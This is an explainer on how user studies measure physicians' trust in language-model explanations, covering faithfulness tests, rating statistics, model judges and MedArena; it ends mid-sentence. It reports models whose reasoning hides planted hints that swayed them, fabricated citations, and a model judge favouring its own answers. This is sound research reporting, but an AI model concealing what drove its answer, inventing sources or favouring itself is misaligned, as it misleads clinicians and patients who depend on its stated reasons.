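# User studies of trust in language-model explanations in high-stakes domains: reasoning ratings, pairwise comparisons and trust questionnaires

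## What these studies measure and the three ways they ask

Physicians, fraud analysts and other professionals now get advice from large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The advice usually comes with an explanation, text meant to show why the answer should be believed. In user studies, researchers show people these explanations and record what they think of them or do with them. The methods come mostly from explainable AI, an older field that built explanations for systems such as image classifiers and risk scores. Researchers in that field never agreed on its terms. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) reviewed 82 user studies and report that most measure understanding, trust and performance, with definitions that vary between papers.

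In an invented case, or vignette, a 61-year-old man comes to an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and a swollen left calf, ten days after a knee replacement. The physician types the findings into a language model, which returns a diagnosis of pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lungs) and advises an urgent CT scan. A paragraph of reasoning follows: recent surgery raises the risk of clots, the swollen calf suggests that one formed in the leg, and clear breath sounds make pneumonia less likely.

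A researcher can ask the physician to rate the soundness of a model's reasoning from 1 to 5, to choose the better of two models' answers to the same case, or to say whether she agrees with the statement "I can trust this system." The rating applies to a single text. When she chooses between two answers, she can prefer one without thinking either is good. The agree-or-disagree statement is normally one of several in a trust questionnaire. It concerns the system as a whole, so her reply may draw on everything she has heard about chatbots. The researcher can also skip the questions and observe whether she orders the scan.

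### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve a goal under uncertainty, a standard definition from the human-factors researchers Lee and See. Trustworthiness is a property of the system and means how far it deserves to be depended on. Reliance is the behaviour of following the system's advice.

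Trust, trustworthiness and reliance can easily differ. Suppose the physician has had a month of good answers and would tell a researcher that she trusts the system, but nobody has noticed that it misses a third of clots in surgical patients. Department rules send this patient for a leg ultrasound first, and she follows them. Her trust is high, but trustworthiness and reliance are low. Now suppose the system is right in 97 of 100 such cases, but she saw one of its errors last week and overrides it tonight. Only trustworthiness is high. In a third case, the system is mediocre and she knows it, but she orders the scan because overriding the advice means filling in a form. Only reliance is high, though in a log of her decisions it would look the same as confidence in the system.

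Pyae has some evidence that attitude and behaviour are separate in practice. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, most of them students, agreement with "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" had no detectable correlation with agreement that one double-checks before acting (r = .01). The evidence is limited because the survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and the checking was self-reported. Excluding five people who gave the same reply to every item moved the correlation to −.12, the direction common sense would predict, so the survey is evidence against a strong link but doesn't rule out a weak one.

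Behaviour is also an ambiguous measure of trust. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, classified 368,644 user replies to checkable chatbot answers and found that 28.7% asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, users carried on, and one cannot tell from a transcript whether they believed the answer. Biswas and Lin also repeat an older warning against treating observed dependence as a sign of trustworthiness. The better experiments therefore look for appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Overreliance means following incorrect advice.

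### Which text the reader sees

The physician's paragraph could have been produced in several ways. A reasoning trace is the text a model generates before its final answer. A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the trace that users see in its place. A post-hoc explanation is a justification written after the answer, for instance when the user asks why. On a screen, all three may look like a paragraph of medical argument.

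As of late 2026, the large American developers do not disclose the raw trace. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* describes the visible text as "never the raw chain of thought" but a summary written by a different model. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 return this summary only if the programmer requests it. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning and supplies a summary only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar setting for its "thought summaries". These settings apply to the programming interface that a hospital's software supplier would use; the companies' own chat apps may differ.

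Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead, according to Amazon Web Services' *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026). DeepSeek R1 still exposes its reasoning trace, so Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used it in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* when they wanted people to read real traces.

The difference affects what a rating measures. A physician who rates a summary is partly rating the summarising model's writing. The summary can also match the answer only loosely. In OpenAI's own sample, which asks for the capital of France, the summary mentions adding a hint of the city's charm, but the answer is one plain sentence naming Paris.

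### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to its reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) split faithfulness into four conditions, which the embolism case can illustrate.

- **Causal relevance.** Each step has to matter. If the reasoning could state that the calf is normal and the diagnosis would stay the same, the step about the calf was idle.
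- **Causal dependence.** The diagnosis has to follow from the reasoning. An argument assembled to fit a diagnosis that the model had reached by some other route fails here.
- **Completeness.** The explanation has to disclose every critical factor. If a triage nurse had typed "PE?" in the notes and this tipped the answer, the paragraph must mention it.
- **Soundness.** The steps should meet the standards of good reasoning. Barez and colleagues hold this one more loosely, since a model can reason badly and a faithful account would then show bad reasoning.

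They do not ask an explanation to recount every internal computation, only the causes that mattered.

Researchers usually test completeness by planting a cause for the model's answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, did this with 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and three leading models of 2025: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without hints, the models answered 86% to 92% correctly. When the researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", where B was wrong, the models picked the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time (51%), and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Afolabi and colleagues concede that models trained to follow instructions may well follow a hint. Leaving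 the hint out of the explanation is harder to excuse, because the reader gets an argument for a wrong answer with no sign of where the answer came from.

A second test in the same paper needs more caution. For each step of its reasoning, the model quoted the part of the question it had used, and the researchers blanked out that passage and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. But exam cases contain many redundant clues, so an answer can depend on all of them together and still stay the same when any one is removed. The paper also reports that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong. For GPT-5, the first rate is based on eight questions and the second on 92, and its average accuracy fell slightly after the removals.

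Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, examined the traces themselves, using 498 general and scientific questions and 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run. Six kinds of hint pointed the models to a wrong answer. One claimed that a Stanford professor favoured it, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young kept the 10,276 runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer and had a separate model judge whether the trace acknowledged the hint. On average 69.7% did, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The figure for the professor hint was 53.9%, which is a concern for medicine, where doctors often know a senior colleague's opinion of a case before they assess it.

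These percentages depend partly on how they are measured. A second method of classifying Young's traces put the average at 82.6%. DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. Young attributes the gap to blunter hints, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge. Barez and colleagues note a published caution that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Even on the generous counts, a sizeable share of the answers swayed by a hint came with reasoning that did not mention it.

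Young searched for words connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, which are the text users actually read. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A keyword search is crude, since a text can mention a professor without admitting that the hint decided the answer, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost sixty points.

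Other medical tests had similar results, with weaker models or less detail. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) altered clinical details in exam questions. Across eleven small open models, the reasoning did not mention the new detail and the answer did not change for 72.9% of the alterations. When the researchers changed "acute" mountain sickness to "chronic", one model went on discussing the acute form. Clinicians who checked a sample judged the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of cases, so the unchanged answers alone do not show a failure. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a study of 150 exam questions, found that correct answers often came with less faithful reasoning than incorrect ones.

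### Why a rating captures only plausibility

Suppose two models write the same paragraph about the embolism, citing the surgery and the calf. The first model based its answer on those findings, but the second based its answer on the nurse's "PE?". Only the first explanation is faithful, but the physician sees the same words and can only give both the same score. Rewording the rating scale or recruiting more physicians, or more expert ones, would not help. If fifty physicians agreed, the researcher would know that the paragraph convinces physicians, but not whether it is faithful.

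Readers can sometimes find grounds to suspect an explanation, but they cannot confirm from the text that it is faithful. An attentive reader can catch some unfaithful reasoning because it contradicts itself. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct value, 13, without acknowledging the change. A physician who has seen the triage note can also notice that the model's explanation omits it, though she still cannot tell whether the note affected the model's answer.

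This limit is not always reflected in how papers describe their results. Afolabi and colleagues also had five physicians rate the models' replies to 30 patient questions from an online forum, and their abstract calls the result an assessment of "explanation faithfulness". The scales asked about logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. These are useful to know, but a physician can judge all of them from the reply without learning how the model arrived at it. This is a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a measure captures the quality it is named after. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of instruments for scoring such reasoning, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in them. Trust ratings also fail to capture faithfulness. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people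 who saw explanations one at a time found unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones.

Reasoning that an expert finds plausible is still useful. If the physician can check every step against the patient, she has good reason to order the scan, whatever went on inside the model. Faithfulness matters more when she cannot check the steps, or when she reads the reasoning to predict where the system will fail next. Researchers often assume that the reasoning is faithful. In a sample of papers that Barez and colleagues sorted with the help of a language model, 14 of the 35 on medical AI made central claims that hold only if the stated reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning.

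### Terms for reading the designs

In a between-subjects design, each participant sees one version of what is being tested. Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, so one group read traces, another read summaries, and so on. In a within-subjects design, each participant sees every version. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, each rater scored all 90 replies, 30 from each model, without knowing which model had written which. The within-subjects design cancels out the difference between strict and lenient raters, but one reply can affect how a rater judges the next, so the researchers shuffled the order. The design can also make a study look bigger than it is, because five physicians scoring 90 replies produce 450 ratings from a sample of only five people.

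Randomisation means assigning participants to versions by chance. It makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so the researcher can attribute a difference in results to the explanation. With 25 people in a group, one group can still be noticeably more sceptical than another by chance.

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. Pyae's correlation between trust and checking had an interval from −.15 to .17, on a scale where −1 and 1 are perfect relationships and 0 is none. That range is compatible with a weak relationship in either direction, but not easily with a strong one. When the interval around a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

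An effect size measures how large a difference is. Statistical significance doesn't show this, because even a trivial difference will be significant in a big enough sample. The most common effect size is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation (the typical spread of the scores). On a five-point scale, Pyae's respondents rated their satisfaction with chatbots an average of 0.88 points higher than their sense of control over them. The standard deviation of this gap across respondents was about 1.2, so d is 0.72. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Pyae could use the standard deviation of the gap only because everyone answered both questions. A between-subjects study must divide by the spread of scores within its groups, so the same d can represent different numbers of points in the two designs.

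## Physicians score and rank diagnostic reasoning

In *Do I Trust the AI?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 37 physicians to score and rank language models' and other physicians' analyses of nine clinical cases. They published their scales, screen layout and most of their statistics, so readers can check what the scores measure. The study is separate from *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, whose first author is also called Xu.

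### How the study produced its scores

Five senior physicians wrote nine cases: two each in orthopaedics, neurology, gastroenterology and cardiology, and one in infectious disease. Each case went to six general-purpose models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-V3, and to three doctors: a senior specialist, a junior specialist and a doctor from another field. The models and doctors did not receive the full file and had to question a simulated patient, played by another language model, which revealed findings only when asked. In the embolism case, a model would have had to ask about recent operations to learn of the knee replacement. Each analysis ended with diagnoses, the reasons for them and principles of treatment. The reasons were written for a reader, so the study does not cover raw reasoning traces.

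The human comparison group was smaller and less specialized than its labels suggest. Eight physicians filled all 27 places, and in five of the nine cases the "junior specialist" came from a different specialty. For example, a neurology resident took that role in both cardiology cases because of earlier rotations in internal medicine.

The researchers then put every response into a uniform written style, since physicians in the pilot interviews had noticed that models were politer and explained more. Raters therefore scored edited text, which may read better or worse than what a model would show a clinician.

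The scoring dimensions came from these pilot interviews. Eleven physicians thought aloud while they reviewed the analyses, and two of the authors grouped their comments into themes. Seven dimensions resulted:

- **Inquiry logic:** whether the questions and tests followed a sensible order and narrowed the possibilities.
- **Diagnostic accuracy:** whether the diagnosis was correct.
- **Diagnostic coverage:** whether it included complications and secondary conditions.
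- **Reasoning soundness:** whether the argument rested on evidence and a traceable clinical logic.
- **Treatment appropriateness:** whether the plan followed guidelines and standard practice.
- **Treatment coverage:** whether it dealt with secondary problems and follow-up as well.
- **Clinical acceptability:** whether a physician could accept the response and act on it in practice.

Raters scored each dimension from 1 to 5, with written descriptions, called anchors, for three of the five scores. For diagnostic accuracy, 1 meant a severe misdiagnosis that would lead to serious harm, 3 an inaccurate diagnosis in the right direction, and 5 a completely correct one. Anchors make it more likely that physicians mean the same thing by a given score. But the lowest anchor here combines being wrong with being dangerous, so a plainly wrong but harmless diagnosis has no obvious place on the scale.

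Raters also ranked the nine analyses of each case from best to worst. Xu and colleagues had first tried a single overall score, but found it too demanding and too sensitive to the order of presentation. Sorting the analyses into good, medium and poor was too coarse. In the final version, raters sorted them into these three tiers and then ranked the analyses within each tier.

Raters saw reference answers next to each analysis. This makes sense if the aim is to mark answers correctly, but it changes what the scores show about trust. A physician treating a patient has no answer key, and her trust matters because she doesn't know whether the model is right. The raters' scores for diagnostic accuracy mostly reflect how well each analysis matches the reference answer. Their reasoning scores may shift too, since a line of questioning tends to look more logical to someone who already knows the correct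 diagnosis.

### How far the physicians agreed

Kendall's W measures how closely several people agree when they rank the same items. It is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when every item's ranks add up to the same total.

Suppose three physicians rank four analyses of the embolism case, A to D. The first ranks them A, B, C, D, the second A, C, B, D, and the third B, A, D, C. Adding up the ranks gives A a total of 4 (1 + 1 + 2), B 6, C 9 and D 11. If the physicians had no shared opinion, each total would be close to the average of 7.5. The totals differ from it by −3.5, −1.5, 1.5 and 3.5, and the squares of these differences add up to S = 29. For m raters and n items,

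W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

With m = 3 and n = 4, this is 348 / 540, or 0.64.

The second and third physicians' rankings are uncorrelated, even though this value of W may sound like strong agreement. W is easier to interpret when converted to the average correlation between pairs of raters, (mW − 1) / (m − 1), which is 0.47 in the example.

In the study's rankings, W ranged from 0.39 to 0.67 across cases. The published test statistics imply 20 to 26 raters per case, so two physicians' rankings of the same case correlated at about 0.36 on average in the case with the least agreement and 0.65 in the case with the most. All of the results were highly significant, but that is weak evidence of close agreement, because 20 people ranking at random would produce an average W of only 0.05.

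| Case | Specialty | W for rankings of the nine analyses | W for dimension scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infectious disease | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Orthopaedics | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | Orthopaedics | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Neurology | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 5 | Neurology | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 6 | Gastroenterology | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| 7 | Cardiology | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| 8 | Gastroenterology | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| 9 | Cardiology | 0.39 | 0.44 |

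Xu and colleagues expected harder cases to cause more disagreement. Case 5, a rare disease affecting several organ systems, fits that expectation, but case 9, a common heart condition, had the lowest agreement. Agreement was probably easier than it would be in practice, because the analyses ranged from those by the best models to those by doctors working outside their field, which raters mostly put last. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 most often took the first two places, with the senior specialists just behind. Ranking two good analyses is harder, and W does not distinguish the easy choices from the hard ones.

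For the dimension scores, W fell below 0.3 in cases 3, 6 and 7, which the paper describes as pronounced disagreement. However, this W appears to measure whether raters put the seven dimensions in the same order, for instance whether they scored coverage lower than inquiry logic, rather than whether they agreed on which analysis was good. In case 7, the test statistic of 12.90 matches the published p-value of 0.04 if raters were ordering seven items, but would give 0.12 if they were ordering nine. Case 7 has the lowest W for dimensions and the joint highest for rankings, which is consistent because the two columns of the table measure different things. If all seven dimensions earn similar scores, their order is mostly noise, even among physicians who agree about everything else. Average scores across the study did lie close together, between 2.8 and 3.4.

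The paper does not report a statistic that measures agreement on the scores themselves, such as an intraclass correlation calculated on the scores for each analysis. It compares raters who worked in a case's specialty with those who did not, and finds no significant difference on any dimension. With only nine cases, that test could easily miss a real difference. The specialists gave lower scores on all seven dimensions, with a gap of d = 0.76 for treatment coverage (p = 0.07).

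### Seven qualities or one impression

Cronbach's alpha measures how closely a set of items move together. Researchers normally report it for questionnaires, to show that several questions measure the same thing. For k items with an average correlation of r between them, and similar spread, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

The paper reports an alpha of 0.906 for its seven dimensions, and solving the formula gives an average correlation of about 0.58 between them. Alpha also rises with the number of items. At the same average correlation, two items would have an alpha of 0.73 and fourteen items 0.95. A high alpha can therefore come from a long list of items that are only moderately related.

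A high alpha is welcome in a trust questionnaire, whose items are supposed to measure one attitude, but less welcome for Xu and colleagues, who wanted to measure seven distinguishable qualities. They describe their alpha as excellent consistency and concede some overlap. Diagnostic accuracy and reasoning soundness correlated at 0.76, and the two treatment dimensions at 0.83, so the pairs share about 58% and 69% of their variation. The paper counts dimensions as distinct if they correlate below 0.7. That threshold is lenient for single-item scores, because random error lowers the correlations and the underlying judgements are probably more closely related than the scores are.

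One possible cause is the halo effect, in which an overall impression affects ratings of particular qualities. A physician sees that the model found the embolism, thinks well of it, and then scores its questioning and treatment plan more generously. She would form that impression early because the correct diagnosis is on her screen.

The correlations may also be real. A doctor who finds the embolism is more likely to prescribe the right drug, so good diagnoses and good treatment plans would go together even if raters judged each one independently. Some overlap also comes from the definitions, because the paper defines clinical acceptability to include the coherence of the reasoning and the feasibility of the treatment, which other dimensions cover.

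About 20 physicians scored each analysis, so the ratings could help separate these explanations. If physicians who scored a diagnosis higher than their colleagues did also tended to score the treatment in the same analysis higher, the quality of the text could not explain the pattern, because they all read the same text. The pattern would suggest either a halo effect or that some physicians are more generous in general. Researchers could check for generosity by comparing each physician's scores with that physician's own average. A cleaner test would be an experiment that scrambles the order of the questions, leaves the diagnosis and treatment unchanged, and checks whether the treatment score also falls.

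Some evidence suggests that raters did more than record one impression. In the rare neurological case, Gemini 2.5 Pro found a diagnosis that most of the others missed, but its reasoning was incoherent and did not support the answer. In every case, the physicians also agreed more than expected by chance on which dimensions were stronger and which were weaker. This agreement is only weak evidence, because some anchors may be harder to satisfy than others. It seems safest to treat the seven scores as an overall judgement plus some information about particular strengths, and not to read much into a difference of a few tenths between a model's reasoning and accuracy scores.

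### What predicted a high rank

To find out which dimensions mattered most to the physicians, Xu and colleagues fitted a regression for ordered outcomes that predicts an analysis's rank from its seven scores. One extra point for clinical acceptability, with the other scores unchanged, lowered the odds of a worse rank by about 44%. An extra point for treatment appropriateness, the weakest predictor, lowered them by 16%.

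| Dimension | Coefficient (more negative = better rank) |
|---|---|
| Clinical acceptability | −0.58 |
| Inquiry logic | −0.44 |
| Diagnostic accuracy | −0.36 |
| Reasoning soundness | −0.33 |
| Treatment coverage | −0.26 |
| Diagnostic coverage | −0.23 |
| Treatment appropriateness | −0.18 |

The paper concludes that physicians care most about whether they could act on a response and least about its treatment advice, but neither conclusion is secure. Asking whether a response is acceptable in practice is close to asking whether it is good overall, so we would expect that score to predict the overall rank. The two treatment dimensions correlate at 0.83, so the regression divides their shared effect between them. Their coefficients sum to −0.44, the same as the coefficient for inquiry logic. The standard errors are 0.07 to 0.09, so the order of the dimensions in the middle rows could also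 change in a new sample.

The published percentages for raters, cases, analysts, their combinations and the residual add up to 100 without the seven scores, so they divide up only the variance that remains once the scores are taken into account. The residual's 65.5% is a share of that remaining variance, although the paper's discussion of limitations treats it as the part of the rankings that the model could not explain. The scores themselves have a large effect on rank. According to the published coefficients, an analysis with one more point on every dimension would move up about two places out of nine.

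The paper also reports that the scores predict the rankings with 86% pairwise accuracy. This figure comes from a Bradley–Terry model, which treats each ranking as a set of head-to-head comparisons. The researchers fitted the model to 70% of the data and tested it on the rest. It ordered about 31 of the 36 pairs formed by the nine analyses as the physician had, but it reproduced the whole ranking in only 7% of cases. The paper also gives a Kendall's tau of 0.73. Tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so this is essentially the same result (0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72).

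The 86% mainly shows that physicians were consistent with themselves, because the scores and ranks came from the same physician, about the same text, in the same sitting. Someone who has just put an analysis in the "good" tier is unlikely to give it a row of 2s. Holding back part of the data for testing doesn't change this. A stronger test would predict one physician's ranking from another's scores. The result would almost certainly be lower, since a rough conversion from the agreement between raters implies that two physicians ordered the same pair the same way only about 62% to 73% of the time.

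### Perceived capability and benchmark accuracy

Xu and colleagues used the weights from the Bradley–Terry model to combine the seven scores into a Perceived Capability Score for each language model. They compared this score with how often the model's first diagnosis was correct on DiagnosisArena, a test built from real clinical cases. Models that did better on the test generally seemed more capable to the physicians. According to the paper's introduction, perceived capability rose "at a diminishing rate rather than linearly", so the same gain in accuracy raised it less when a model was already more accurate.

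The claim rests on six models. A straight line accounts for 90% of the variation in perceived capability (R² = 0.897). The paper instead uses a LOESS curve, which joins many small local regressions, because it accounts for 97%. But a flexible curve will nearly always pass closer to six points than a line does, and one more model could straighten the curve or bend it the other way. The paper also reports a smaller residual spread for the curve, 3.3 against 6.4. The ratio of these two figures is what one would expect if both calculations divided by the same number, which makes no allowance for the curve's extra flexibility.

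The scale itself probably also causes some flattening. Physicians can't give more than 5 points, so the best models' scores bunch together near the top, however impressed the raters are. The results section calls the flattening a "possible pattern", which is more cautious than the wording in the introduction. The data do support the claim that, for these six models, physicians rating with an answer key broadly agreed with a benchmark that also uses one.

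### Knowing who wrote the answer

Raters may judge the same text differently if they know that a machine wrote it, so some researchers hide the source, which is called blinding. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, a 2024 review, found that 41 of 142 studies reported blinding, 20 were unblinded and 80 gave no information. Xu and colleagues standardised the style of their analyses but don't state clearly whether raters knew the source. At least two of the physicians they quote refer to what "the LLM" suggested, so some raters seem to have known or guessed. Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking raters at the end who they think wrote each text.

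*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026) compared blinded and unblinded ratings at a hospital in southern Israel. Five physicians brought dilemmas from their practice. In the first stage, they put 25 to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence (a search and answer tool for clinicians) and rated the answers, knowing which system had produced each. In the second, they submitted 25 new dilemmas. For each, researchers collected answers from the same three systems and one written by a human researcher, and formatted all four similarly before the physicians rated them blind.

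The median satisfaction with the models' answers was 4.0 out of 5 in both stages (75 ratings in each, p = 0.90). Knowing the source may still affect satisfaction, because the stages also differed in other ways. The dilemmas were different, and in the first stage the physicians asked the questions themselves and could follow up as many as ten times, whereas in the second they received a finished text from someone else. A dislike of machine-written text could have cancelled out the satisfaction of having steered the conversation. The sample was also too small to reliably detect differences of less than about half a point, according to the study's calculation with a typical spread of one point.

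To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to show different physicians the same answer, randomly labeled as written by a colleague or by a model.

The comparison within the blinded stage is cleaner because all four answers addressed the same dilemma. Physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010). Overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. With eight questions and p-values this close to 0.05, the differences in reliability and new information could easily be due to chance.

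Ben Shitrit and colleagues also checked the citations in the answers. Of the papers that o1 cited, 65% did not exist, yet physicians were no less satisfied with its answers. None of OpenEvidence's citations were invented, but physicians were no more satisfied with its answers. Across the models, satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with citation quality. The physicians were not using these answers to treat patients, so they had less reason to look up references than they would have had on the ward. Still, they were asked whether the report was reliable, and their median rating was 4 out of 5.

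### Replacing physicians with a model judge

Physicians are expensive and slow to recruit, so researchers increasingly use another language model to do the scoring, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 such studies: 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Researchers who compared judges with human experts often found moderate to strong agreement, but it varied widely by task. The review also lists known biases toward the first of two answers, longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, and text from a related model.

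Whether a language model can replace physician raters depends on the purpose of the study. If the physicians are there to find errors, a model that finds the same errors can replace them. But when a study measures whether physicians find an explanation convincing, a model's score can only be a prediction of theirs. The evidence so far is mostly about finding errors.

Language-model judges do best on narrow tasks. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to extract diagnoses from text, find a diagnosis's position in a list, and decide whether a model had repeated a clinician's suggestion. Each judge had an F1 score of at least 0.97, based on checks by a single clinician. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of correct items that the judge flags.) The 37 physicians had a fairly similar task, since they rated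 diagnostic accuracy with the reference answer on screen.

Judges' scores for open-ended quality also sometimes correlate well with experts' scores. In *ClinDEF* (2025), a judge's scores for diagnostic reasoning correlated at 0.80 to 0.87 with those of two physicians and a doctoral student trained in diagnosis. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), the correlation with physicians' scores for clinical notes on one dataset ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the scoring rubric. However, correlation ignores constant differences, so a judge that scored every answer one point higher than the physicians did would correlate perfectly with them but pass answers that they would fail.

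*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can do a harder task, finding answers to patients that leave out something important. GPT-5 Mini and two open models judged 540 answers that clinicians had marked for omissions and 1,281 from HealthBench, a large public benchmark. Their AUC, the chance that a model gives a complete answer a better score than an incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is equal to guessing. Even with these scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones.

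The judges agreed with the clinicians no more closely on reasons than on verdicts. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission in only 24.6% of cases, and in 30.2% their reasons had nothing in common. For example, both called an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy incomplete. The clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was a missing list of conditions, such as preeclampsia, that rule out the exercise.

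These figures call for caution. GPT-5 Mini, one of the judges under test, also determined whether two reasons matched, guided by a small set of examples that two of the authors had labelled. None of the three models is close to the best models of late 2026. For HealthBench, the "clinician" verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying criteria that clinicians had written. When DeLucia and colleagues gave the judges the same criteria as a checklist, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They set this result aside as circular because one model was in effect reproducing another's marking.

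Newer models also struggled to reproduce physicians' rankings in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs of answers that 149 physicians had compared, using the same five questions about accuracy, usefulness and sourcing. The models generally agreed with the physicians on which of the four systems that produced the answers was best. Across the full ranking, their average tau with the physicians was 0.467 for Gemini, 0.267 for Claude and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which favoured its own answers even though authorship was hidden. Combining the three judges into a jury did not help (−0.067).

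With only four systems there are six pairs to order, so one swapped pair changes tau by 0.33 on any one question. The physicians rated Claude and Gemini almost equally on accuracy, so the order of that pair is close to random. The judges also ran with minimal reasoning and a simple prompt. OpenEvidence, which makes the top-ranked system, supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the authors are independent of the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The physicians did not agree closely with one another. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the questions and 0.09 on how easy an answer was to verify. No judge can closely match individual physicians who differ this much, though averaging over hundreds of comparisons should remove much of that noise from the overall ranking.

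A model judge that agrees with physicians on one quality may therefore disagree with them on another. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends checking a judge against physicians separately for each criterion. The seven dimensions in *Do I Trust the AI?* would need seven such checks. There is no answer key for clinical acceptability, the score most closely tied to the physicians' rankings. The kind of reasoning may matter as much as the criterion, since a judge that correctly assesses whether the evidence supports a diagnosis may miss that a treatment comes too late. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports that none of the 49 studies it covers tested judges separately on diagnosis, prognosis, treatment and coordination of care.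 A physician can also decline to score a case outside her competence, but whether a model judge can recognise when it should do the same is an open question, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026).

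## Clinicians choose between two answers

The 37 physicians who scored diagnostic analyses worked on cases that senior colleagues had written, each with a reference answer. On MedArena, a website that Stanford researchers run, clinicians ask their own questions. Two language models answer side by side, and the clinician votes without knowing which models they are. MedArena uses the same format and most of the same statistical methods as Chatbot Arena, a public website where anyone can vote.

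### What the votes cover

Clinicians sign in through Doximity, a professional network for doctors, or with a US healthcare provider identification number, according to Stanford HAI's *MedArena* (2025), the university's announcement of the project. They can ask follow-up questions before they vote, and did so in about 20% of conversations. They can vote for A, B, a tie or neither, and add a reason.

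By 1 November 2025, 357 verified clinicians had taken part, and the developers had collected 1,571 votes on 12 models. Their count of votes per person covers 305 people, who cast about five each on average, though a few cast many more. Stanford HAI reported over 1,200 votes in late April 2025, less than two months after the general release, so the next six months added fewer than 400. The developers published the November figures in March 2026 and do not seem to have released a newer leaderboard. All 12 models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to which model a clinician should use now, but the votes are more useful as evidence of how clinicians choose.

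About a third of the questions were about medical knowledge of the kind exams test. Another third concerned treatment, and about a fifth described a case. Most of the rest were requests for help with paperwork or with explaining something to a patient. Exam-style tests don't cover most of these questions. The person voting also asked the question, so she knows why she asked it and what would help her.

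This realism has drawbacks. Each question has only one judge, so researchers cannot calculate rater agreement. Among the 149 physicians who compared OpenEvidence with general models, agreement was modest. There is also no reference answer. Each vote covers the whole answer, so it doesn't show whether a clinician preferred A for its explanation or its dosing advice.

### How votes become ratings

The Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. It gives every language model a single strength, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

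P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chatbot Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. In practice, a computer adjusts the strengths to maximize the sum of log P(winner beats loser) over all votes.

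Leaderboards then stretch the strengths onto a scale borrowed from chess. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, give the formula for a gap between two ratings, R_A and R_B:

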